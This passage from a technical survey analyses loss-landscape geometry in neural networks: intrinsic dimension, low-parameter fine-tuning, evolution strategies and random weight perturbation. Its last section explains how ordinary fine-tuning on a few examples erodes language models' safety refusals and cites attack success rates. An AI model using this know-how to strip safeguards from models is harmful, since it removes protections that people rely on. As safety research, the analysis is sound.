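where σ is a smooth activation function. As ε shrinks, this approaches x·σ′(wx), which neither unit could compute alone. At ε = 0.01 the output weights are ±50, and at ε = 0.001 they are ±500.

The loss along the channel is approximately L₀ + hε², where L₀ is its limit and h is a positive constant. Moving from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 lowers the loss by only about 0.0001h, although the output weights grow tenfold. As ε shrinks, the sharpness across the channel grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent therefore reaches the edge of stability and stalls there, at an ε proportional to the square root of the learning rate. The point where it stalls looks like an ordinary flat minimum at finite weights.

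Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from random starts on several regression tasks. In every task, a substantial share of the runs ended in channels, and rougher target functions produced more of them. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best solution was at the end of a channel. A small penalty on large weights would have kept training from reaching it. The researchers expect channels in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

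### Intrinsic dimension

The dimension of the solution set indicates how many numbers a search has to get right. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate this with a problem of 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten equations leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. Li and colleagues call the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10, the *intrinsic dimension* of the problem.

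For a real network nobody can calculate this number directly, so they measure it by training in a random subspace. They write the weights as

w = w₀ + Pz,

where w₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with k columns, and z is a list of k numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. Then they increase k until a solution appears. In the example, substituting this formula leaves ten linear equations in k unknowns. With k = 9 they almost surely have no solution, and with k = 10 they almost surely have exactly one. The experiment found solutions at ten dimensions, as expected.

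This is consistent with the tiny overlap between a random direction and a fixed low-dimensional subspace. The random subspace captures little of any particular step, but a point in it has to satisfy only ten equations and can make up for the small overlaps by lying farther from w₀. With k = 50 in the example, the nearest solution inside the subspace is typically about five times as far from w₀ as the nearest solution overall. The extra distance doesn't matter if the solution set is flat and endless. In a network, the loss changes shape over long distances, so the extra distance can put solutions out of reach, and the measured dimension may exceed the number of equations.

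A network rarely reaches exactly zero loss, so Li and colleagues set a threshold. They counted a network as a solution if its performance was at least 90% of that of the best fully trained one. For the digit images of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found:

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
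| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

Fitting ten outputs exactly on 50,000 digit images would mean satisfying 500,000 equations, yet 750 adjustable numbers were enough for roughly 90% accuracy. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a change that helps with one usually helps with many. Random labels remove this advantage, and memorizing them took 3.8 adjustable numbers per image. When Li and colleagues required full performance instead of 90%, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as the number of weights.

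They also measured 20 fully connected networks on MNIST whose sizes varied by a factor of 24. The intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that was probably noise. Almost every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the solution set and left the difficulty of the task about the same.

### Fine-tuning in a few hundred dimensions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They used the pretrained weights as the starting point w₀, so z = 0 meant no fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, an ordinary random matrix with 1,000 columns would have taken 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random transformation that does not need to be stored in full. They also scaled each layer's part of the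 change separately.

RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 dimensions to learn whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 to learn whether two questions mean the same. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed about 1,600 and 8,000. Across a wide range of models, those with more weights tended to need fewer dimensions. The models' pretraining also differed, however, and Aghajanyan and colleagues could not afford to vary size alone. In another experiment, they pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks along the way. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining did not include those tasks.

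The 90% threshold makes these numbers look more impressive than they are. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, a solution needs only 76.5% to meet it. On a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, where guessing scores 50%, that is about three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used way to fine-tune with few parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a change AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 8,192. This resembles training in a random subspace, except that training chooses both A and B, and the possible changes do not form a flat subspace because A and B are multiplied together. Even with r = 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-weight model.

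Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the dominant input and output directions of each weight matrix and learns only how to recombine them. It builds the recombination from fixed random matrices, multiplied by a few trainable numbers that many layers share. The researchers trained these numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

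With 13 trainable parameters, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model reached about 91% on GSM8K. The size of the gain is uncertain because the untrained model's score is 76% in the main text but 88.2% in the results table. The gain is clearer on harder tests. In the same table, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters thus gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

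Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits, far too few to encode how to solve mathematical problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Other results fit this explanation. Small updates helped larger models more, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters, perhaps because the model also has to learn irrelevant details of each solution. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

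### What a low intrinsic dimension leaves open

A small intrinsic dimension for fine-tuning does not mean that a few hundred numbers could replace pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured small dimensions because they started from pretrained weights, and the dimensions were larger at earlier checkpoints. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet from random weights, more than 500,000 dimensions out of 1.25 million were not enough for a reliable solution. For language models, the codes of Qiu and colleagues took about one bit per weight, or 7 billion bits for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 208 bits for the 13 parameters. A shorter code may exist, but this gap gives no reason to think that pretraining is low-dimensional.

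A low intrinsic dimension also does not single out one useful subspace. Li and colleagues drew a new random matrix for each run and found that results varied little between draws. Two random 750-dimensional subspaces of the MNIST network's 199,210 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and projecting a vector from one onto the other keeps on average only 0.4% of its squared length. The network can therefore learn the task through weight changes that have almost nothing in common, and blocking any one of these subspaces would leave a vast number of others. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights, so it need not stay in any of them.

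## Random changes to the weights of pretrained language models

Training in a random subspace still uses gradients to set its few adjustable numbers, but *evolution strategies* (ES) use no gradients. The algorithm makes random changes to all of a model's weights, scores each changed model, and moves the weights by an average of the changes, weighted by score. In the worst case, a search that uses only scores needs about d times as many evaluations as one that uses gradients, where d is the number of weights, so few researchers expected ES to work on models with billions of weights.

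### Thirty copies of a model

Each round starts from weights θ. The algorithm makes N copies, θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a standard Gaussian vector with one entry per weight and σ sets the size of the change. It runs every copy on a set of problems and records a score Rᵢ. The update is

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, with Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/s,

where α is the step size, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the N scores. The weights move towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The unchanged model's own score does not appear in the formula, so the update would be the same if every copy had scored ten points lower.

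Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion, using 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 31.2% to 66.8%. With the same number of problem evaluations, PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement-learning methods for language models, reached about 55%. ES used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement-learning settings were tuned separately each time.

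Later results put ES closer to reinforcement learning. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks with ES and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After 100 rounds, ES scored 75.1% on Countdown and GRPO scored 74.5%, but on chemistry questions ES scored 68.1% and GRPO scored 74.9%. After 300 rounds, ES was ahead on all four tasks. ES with 30 copies is therefore competitive, even if its large earlier lead on Countdown does not carry over to other settings.

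### Fifteen thousand units sideways

An update from 30 copies is a very poor estimate of the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate how poor, starting with the case in which the score changes linearly with the weights. The z-score Zᵢ is then uᵢ, the component of copy i's noise along the gradient, which follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The update's component along the gradient is (α/N)Σuᵢ², which averages α for any N because uᵢ² averages 1.

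Each of the other d − 1 directions receives a sum of N random terms with a mean of zero and a total variance of α²/N. The sideways part of the update therefore has a length of about

α√((d − 1)/N).

For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the movement perpendicular to the gradient is about 15,000α. With α = 0.0005, one round moves the weights 0.0005 up the gradient and about 7.6 perpendicular to it. Making the two distances equal would take 7 billion copies.

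Sideways movement only matters if the score curves. Let Q be the Hessian of the score with its sign reversed, so that positive eigenvalues mean the score falls off on both sides. The sideways step then costs α²Tr(Q)/(2N) on average, and the forward step gains αG, where G is the length of the gradient. The update improves the score on average if

N > αTr(Q)/(2G).

The number of weights affects this condition only through the trace and the gradient. If most directions are flat, adding more flat directions makes the update longer without making it worse.

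The condition also explains why larger populations soon stop helping. Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from a run on small Sudoku puzzles and computed 30 independent updates for each of several population sizes. The average gain per update rose with the population and levelled off near 30 copies, although the updates kept getting shorter. Once curvature reduces the gain only slightly, a more accurate update with the same step size adds little.

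### Few curved directions

Liang and colleagues attribute the success of small populations to a landscape that curves in only a few directions. They also propose that the number of these directions does not grow with the size of the model. They illustrate this with a quadratic score in 128 dimensions, where 16 directions have curvature 1 and the other 112 have curvature 0.05. When they ran ES on it, the score rose quickly, peaked and then declined. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 GSM8K maths problems, with ES and with GRPO.

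In the toy model, each round multiplies the distance from the best value along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − αλ, then adds fresh noise. The steep directions settle within about 1/α rounds, which produces the early gains. The weakly curved directions take 20 times as long, and noise builds up in them during that time. Weaker curvature lets the weights drift proportionally further, but the same drift also raises the loss less, so every direction eventually adds about the same amount to the loss. The 112 weakly curved directions therefore account for seven eighths of the final loss. Slightly curved directions are harmless in a short run, but they raise the loss in a long one unless the population grows or the step size shrinks.

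Liang and colleagues also tested whether larger models need larger populations of random changes. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, they scored 240 changes on each of three tasks and estimated the average gain from the best of N changes. The gain flattened at about 30 to 40 changes, regardless of model size.

The result is good evidence that the required population does not grow with the number of weights. It is much weaker evidence that few directions curve, because a simpler argument from local linearity predicts the same result. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) prove in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that if the score is locally linear, the effect of a random change has a standard deviation of σG in any number of dimensions. This is because the cosine between the change and the gradient shrinks like 1/√d, while the length of the change grows like √d.

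The best of N changes then gains σG times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian numbers, which is about 2.0 for N = 30 and 3.7 for N = 5,000. Trying 167 times as many changes therefore less than doubles the gain. The theorem assumes that σ is small enough for curvature not to matter. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that this holds around σ = 0.0001 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, while the ES runs on Qwen 2.5 7B used σ = 0.001.

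### Learning from copies that are all worse

Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B at σ = 0.001 on 800 Sudoku puzzles, and separately on 800 Countdown puzzles, for 500 rounds each. Early on, a sizeable share of the perturbed copies scored higher than the current model. Later almost none did, yet the current model kept improving. They call this the *ES paradox*, and they also found it with OLMo 2 7B and with a digit classifier of only 60,000 weights.

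Suppose, for example, that moving a distance σ up the gradient raises the score by 1 point, and that curvature lowers every copy's score by about 10 points. Most copies then score between 9 and 11 points below the current model, so none of the 30 beats it, but their ranking still depends on the gradient. With α = σ/2, the update moves half as far up the gradient as a typical good copy and gains 0.5 points. Its sideways length is about 7.6, compared with 84 for a copy. The drop from curvature grows with the square of this length, so it is about 1/120 as large for the update as for a copy, or 0.08 points. The update therefore scores about 0.42 points above the current model.

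Two experiments by Dailey and colleagues support this account. In the first, they scored the same 300 random directions at several distances from the model. Scores at small and large distances were positively correlated in most cases, even where every distant copy was worse than the model. In the second, they replaced the weighted average with the single best copy, scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model still learned, but less than with the average. In the linear case, the scaled update from the best of 30 copies moves the model about 0.37α along the gradient, compared with α for the average.

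With σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies did beat the current model, but training made much less progress. The reason is that scores jitter. Even when the model always picks its most likely token, tiny changes in the weights flip some of its answers, and accuracy jumps up and down over distances much shorter than σ. If this jitter has standard deviation ν, the variance of the copies' scores is

σ²G² + (σ⁴/2)Tr(Q²) + ν².

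Only the first term reflects the gradient. Jitter outweighs it when σ is small, and differences in how much curvature lowers each copy's score outweigh it when σ is large. The best compromise is σ⁴ = 2ν²/Tr(Q²). At this σ, the average copy scores ν√(r/2) below the current model, where r is the effective rank of Q. With a jitter of half a point and an effective rank of 200, that is five points, so even when σ is well chosen, all the copies can easily be worse than the current model.

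The same model implies a minimum number of curved directions. The average copy cannot be more than √(r/2) standard deviations below the current model, where r is the effective rank, because a curvature cost concentrated in a few directions would vary a lot from copy to copy. Late in the Sudoku run, the copies were several standard deviations below. If the gap was five, the effective rank was at least 50. This bound is compatible with Liang and colleagues' proposal if "few" means hundreds or thousands out of billions. Neither group measured the Hessian, so the number remains unknown.

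Dailey and colleagues call the mechanism a new paradigm of optimization, but in their own model of it, the useful part of each update is a step along the gradient, which is how researchers explained ES on small networks in 2017. The new finding is that this step can work with so few copies, even when all of them are worse than the original model.

### Drift and forgetting

The sideways steps add up. If the score does not respond to them, they form a random walk, and the squared distance from the starting weights after T rounds is

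α²Td/N.

Hoy and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For 100 rounds and 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. After four tasks of 100 rounds each, the formula gives 173, and they measured the same. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 on the first task and 1.8 over all four.

Across the whole run, the drift corresponded to a random walk in 96% of Qwen's dimensions, and the figure was 102% in a similar run on Llama-3.2-3B. Almost all directions therefore behaved as if they were flat. However, the test cannot detect weak curvature, because curvature noticeably changes the drift only if it pulls the weights back within a few hundred rounds.

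The ES solution lies about 90 times as far from the starting point as the GRPO solution, and the two weight changes are nearly perpendicular. Yet accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two solutions. This makes sense if the solutions differ mostly in directions that do not affect the four tasks.

Those directions can still affect other abilities. During training on the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Moving the weights in a random direction hurt performance on these tests about as much as moving the same distance along the ES update, so the damage probably came from the drift itself. In the Llama run, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as ES went on to train on the other three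 tasks, but it rose slightly with GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained a model to give shorter answers. ES changed the model's output probabilities much less than GRPO did for a similar reward. However, they trained on only one task, and side effects may be larger when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. Hoy and colleagues report that Immanuel Abdi and colleagues also found substantial forgetting with ES in 2026, in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and attributed it to the size and density of the updates.

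Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further in *HYPER-ES* and call ES on all the weights of such models "highly ineffective". They mainly argue that random changes are almost perpendicular to any useful direction. That is correct, but the Sudoku and Countdown runs show that progress doesn't require a small angle to the gradient. Their concern about drift is better supported.

Their own method first takes seven GRPO steps on each of up to ten subsets of the data, then uses a form of ES to choose how to mix the resulting weight changes. For a model with half a billion weights, this search has 960 dimensions. The method scored about 1% higher than GRPO alone while using 10% fewer gradient steps. Because gradients find the directions and ES only combines them, the method avoids the random walk, but it still needs backpropagation.

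### Guessing without training

If random changes often improve a large model, one could skip the repeated updates and just pick the best guesses. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure how often a single guess helps. Their *solution density* is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that Gaussian noise ε, here with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, raises the model's score s by at least a margin m. They applied 1,000 random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose steadily with model size, and did so for several margins. They compare improvements near a small model to needles in a haystack, and those near a large one to a thicket.

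A high density is less surprising than the needle picture suggests. If the score is locally linear with a nonzero slope, half of all random changes improve it, in any number of dimensions. The density of changes that improve it by a given margin then depends on how that margin compares with σG. If a typical random change shifts the score by 3 points up or down, about 4.8% of changes gain at least 5 points. If curvature also lowers every copy's score by 3 points, the share drops to 0.4%. The rise with model size could come from steeper slopes on these tasks, less curvature or both, and the measurement does not separate these possibilities.

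Gan and Isola also found that the changes were specialized. They scored 500 changes on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. In larger models, a change's rank on one task was a weaker predictor of its rank on another. Pretraining could produce this, because it minimizes an average over many kinds of text. Suppose two tasks have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0, but moving to w = 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.19 and raises the second by 0.21. So even when the weights minimize the average loss, a small change in any direction can improve some individual task.

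They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, copies with randomly changed weights continued a given line in many different ways, some of them better than the original. Small changes to an untrained network did almost nothing. A network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, and no change could improve it. The variety of the training data appears to matter as well as the amount.

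Their algorithm, *RandOpt*, tries 5,000 random changes, scores each on a small training set, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by a vote among the 50 resulting models. With the same amount of training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most tests on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The changes can all be tested at once. On 200 processors, testing 2,000 changes took 3.2 minutes and brought OLMo-3-7B to 70% on Countdown.

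Much of this performance comes from the vote, since keeping only the single best guess worked substantially worse. PPO, GRPO and ES usually answer with one model, but all three reached about 79% on Countdown when Gan and Isola gave each of them 50 votes as well.

Better formatting also explains part of the gain. On GSM8K, a strict checker rejects a correct answer in the wrong format. For a model with 3 billion weights, RandOpt corrected wrong answers on 12.3% of the test problems and fixed the format on another 19.0% that the model had already solved. Part of GRPO's gains also came from better formatting.

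RandOpt also depends on pretraining. It scored near zero on untrained networks of every size, and it did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights.

### Noise on the outputs instead

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then looked for the smallest change that still produced them. Adding noise to a single layer block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recovered much of the gain on Countdown. They then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before choosing one.

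Each "copy" in this version is a list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary. The same numbers are added to the logits at every step and for every question, so one copy might always make "thus" slightly more likely and "so" slightly less likely. The rest of the procedure follows RandOpt, which selects the best 50 copies and takes a vote. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the unchanged model scored 63.3%. With 1,000 guesses, logit noise raised this to 81.3% and weight noise to 74.7%.

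Weight noise needed 5,000 guesses to come close to that, with 80.7%. The other figures for the same model are:

| Method | Guesses | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | None | 66.6% | 87.5% | 63.3% | 38.0% |
| Average of the copies' weights | 1,000 | 68.4% | 87.6% | 62.0% | 36.5% |
| Weight noise with voting | 5,000 | 91.7% | 89.8% | 80.7% | 48.3% |
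| Ordinary random sampling with voting | None | 92.1% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 49.8% |
| Logit noise with voting | 1,000 | 90.7% | 91.9% | 81.3% | 52.5% |

Sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model and taking the most common one does about as well as adding noise to the weights. For a strong model, then, most of the gain comes from voting over varied answers. Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling with voting peaked at 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for weight noise.

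Dufour and colleagues compared both kinds of noise under the original test conditions, using 5,000 guesses for each. The results were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 pairs of model and task. Logit noise was better on three pairs and worse on three.

Weight noise of this size also changes the model's top choice of token largely through its linear effect on the logits. Dufour and colleagues calculated how each weight change would shift the logits if the model responded linearly. This approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the top token, but only 47.2% when the noise was four times as large.

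Gan and Isola's gains are therefore real but do not require a dense set of experts in weight space. Such experts could still exist, since Dufour and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion.

### The same shift for every input

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers a third explanation for why such simple changes work. It examines how LoRA changes a model's *hidden states*, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. The paper splits this change into an average shift that is the same for every input and a remainder that depends on the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the average shift alone kept 85% of the gain in accuracy.

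They then trained only such shifts, using a *shift adapter* that adds one learned vector per layer to the hidden states, the same at every position and for every input. Its mean accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unchanged models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has about 40,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA has 9.2 million. Since the shift is constant, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that for most tasks the model already has the ability, and fine-tuning only switches it on.

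Random weight changes have a similar effect. Adding noise E to a weight matrix adds Ez to its output, where z is the hidden state it receives. If the hidden states have a large average μ across inputs, much of Ez is the constant vector Eμ. When Gröger and colleagues gave LoRA random weights instead of trained ones, the resulting changes for different inputs still pointed largely the same way, with a cosine of 0.84 to their average. A random change to billions of weights may therefore amount largely to a random shift described by tens of thousands of numbers. Adding fixed noise to the logits is the same kind of shift, applied at the end of the network.

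To connect this to thickets, they tried 300 random weight changes on each model, selected the best 20 and tested these on new problems. They call a selected change an expert if it still improves on the original model on the new problems. On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only 20% of the selected changes were experts. Most of the selected changes thus did well on the selection problems partly by luck, which suggests that a density measured on a single set of problems can overstate how many changes are useful.

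The search also found more experts where a trained shift could be changed more without losing most of its gain. Gröger and colleagues rescaled and rotated each trained shift and measured the range over which it kept at least half of its gain. Random search found no experts in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range and found an expert in 17% of cases in the widest quarter. The correlation between the width of this range and the share of experts was 0.43, so width explains only part of the difference.

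The explanation holds less well for arbitrary codes that pretraining could not have taught, such as a letter cipher. On these tasks, the average shift kept only 74% of LoRA's gain. A trained shift adapter could still learn the code, but the adapter itself had to store the code's lookup table. Random guessing is unlikely to find a specific table, so its success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that it would work for skills the model lacks.

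These findings cast more doubt on RandOpt as evidence about weight space than on ES. ES makes its gains with one model that answers each question once, without a vote. Averaging the weights of RandOpt's selected copies barely helped, as the calculation for ES would predict. If the scores were linear and free of jitter, the average of the best 50 out of 1,000 copies would lie about as far up the gradient as four rounds of ES with α = σ/2, whereas the ES runs on language models took hundreds of rounds. Experiments by separate groups have reproduced ES's ability to fine-tune billions of weights with 30 copies. It is still unclear whether this is because only a few directions curve, and measuring the Hessian directly on these tasks would help settle the question.

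## Random directions and the directions that training takes

Harmless fine-tuning often makes models less safe, although a popular argument predicts that it should leave their safety training intact. According to this argument, refusals of harmful requests depend on a small subspace of the weights, and an update for an unrelated task is nearly perpendicular to any such subspace, so it should hardly affect refusals. The prediction fails because the argument treats the update as a random direction.

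### The argument as a theorem

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, state the argument precisely and then dispute it. They score a behaviour, such as refusing, by the average log-probability the model gives to the right responses. After a small change Δ to the weights, this score falls by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. F is the *Fisher information matrix*, whose eigenvalue along a direction is large if moving the weights that way greatly changes the model's probabilities. The k directions with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

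The null model treats the update as a step of length η in a random direction. The expected damage is then η²Tr(F)/(2d), where F is the curvature matrix and d is the number of weights. This is proportional to the average curvature, Tr(F)/d, so it is tiny if only a few of the billions of directions are curved.

The argument works only if the subspace is very small. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. But in a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million, and a random direction has a cosine of about 0.17 with a subspace of that size. The experiment shows that some weights matter much more than others, but not that they are few enough for the argument to work.

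### Harmless data and less safe models

Springer and colleagues cite work by Luxi He and colleagues, in which 100 ordinary instruction-following examples were enough to break a model's refusals. They also ran their own tests on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA and with all weights free, then had another AI model rate its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful):

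| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 pieces of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 answers to harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

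Fine-tuning on a hundred school maths problems damaged Qwen almost as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice. A random update would practically never do that much damage. However, Llama's score did not change in two of the LoRA runs, so the results do not support the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

### A path that bends

The simplest explanation is that the gradient for maths problems overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where it does not. Let x be a direction that lowers the fine-tuning loss and s a direction on which safety depends, and let the loss be

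−x − cxs.

At x = s = 0, the gradient has no component along s. As x grows, however, the gradient along s becomes −cx, and s begins to move. After a short training time t, x is about t and s is about ct²/2. If safety falls by λs²/2, the damage is

λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the overlap existed from the start, the damage would grow like t², and doubling the time would multiply it by four.

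In general, if g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its Hessian, training for time t moves the weights by approximately −tg + (t²/2)Hg. The update can therefore enter the sensitive subspace through Hg even if g is perpendicular to it. Springer and colleagues call this *curvature coupling*. They prove that the weights move into the subspace by an amount of order t² if the coupling is strong enough, and conclude that safety degrades with the fourth power of training time. A developer who only checks the gradient before training would miss this. In the example, deleting the s component from every step would prevent the damage. In a real model, the sensitive subspace rotates as the weights change, so a defence has to keep recomputing it.

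### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the original model is optimal for every behaviour in question. This makes the score's gradient zero, so small changes have no first-order effect on the score. If the gradient is not zero, the score changes in proportion to t, which outweighs t⁴ early in training, and it can rise as well as fall. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one, a quadratic lower bound on the damage from every small change. This still requires the model to be a local optimum, because with a nonzero gradient a small step along it would improve the score, which the bound rules out.

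The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the damage has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the proof's lower bound is negative in the early phase that the law is meant to describe. The proof can be repaired in the special case where the model is optimal and the initial gradient lies entirely in directions that have no first-order effect on the model's probabilities. The damage then cannot be negative, which rules out a t³ term and makes the t⁴ term the leading one. The size of the t⁴ term depends on both the coupling and how the log-probabilities curve along the initial gradient, and the two effects can cancel.

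The experiments measure the eigenvalues of F and the overlap between F and the finished weight change, but they do not test the law. The estimate of F averages gradients from 100 safe responses, so it has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Its low rank is therefore partly a result of the sample size, although the sharp decline among those 100 eigenvalues is informative. When all weights were trained, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a longer update in the same direction scores higher.

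Springer and colleagues consider the second-order analysis to require too much computation. But Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, and Granziol and Juarev have computed these for far larger models. Averaging the squared inner products of Hg with the gradients of each of a few hundred safe responses would give an estimate of the coupling.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) give a different account of the damage in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They found that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss landscape for harmful content, and inferred that safety behaviour moves to less influential regions of parameter space instead of disappearing. Under either account, a random direction is a poor model of the fine-tuning update.

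### Safety basins

Random directions behave as the null model predicts. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions, scaled to the size of each layer, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each changed model answered. The models stayed about as safe as before within a certain distance, then abruptly lost their safety. Peng and colleagues call the region where safety holds steady the *safety basin*.

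Fine-tuning easily moved the model out of this basin. LLaMA2-7B-chat answered 0.2% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 85.2% after five passes over ten harmful examples. In another run, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones kept the share at 0.2%, so the training data determined whether the model left the basin.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found such basins for maths, coding and general knowledge as well, and they were wider in larger models. Peng and colleagues had found that abilities decline gradually, and concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. Different scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues saw flat basins when they marked generated answers right or wrong, and smooth curves when they used probabilities.

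Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, which moves the weights a total distance of more than 800. The number of dimensions does not matter, since 44 random directions in a row without a failure are enough to support this conclusion. But the test only covers what is common among random directions. If safety failed whenever the weights moved more than 0.0038 along one particular direction, about 90% of copies with a noise level of 0.003 would still pass, although each would be about 250 away from the original.

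Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for all directions from the noise test. If a share p of noisy copies pass at noise level σ, then after any change of length D, at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

of the noisy copies around the new weights pass, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls to 50% at D = 0.0038. The single fragile direction in the example attains this bound exactly, so the noise test alone cannot support a stronger one. In the runs of Hoy and colleagues, reinforcement learning on one task moved a 4-billion-weight model by 1.0, which is 260 times as far.

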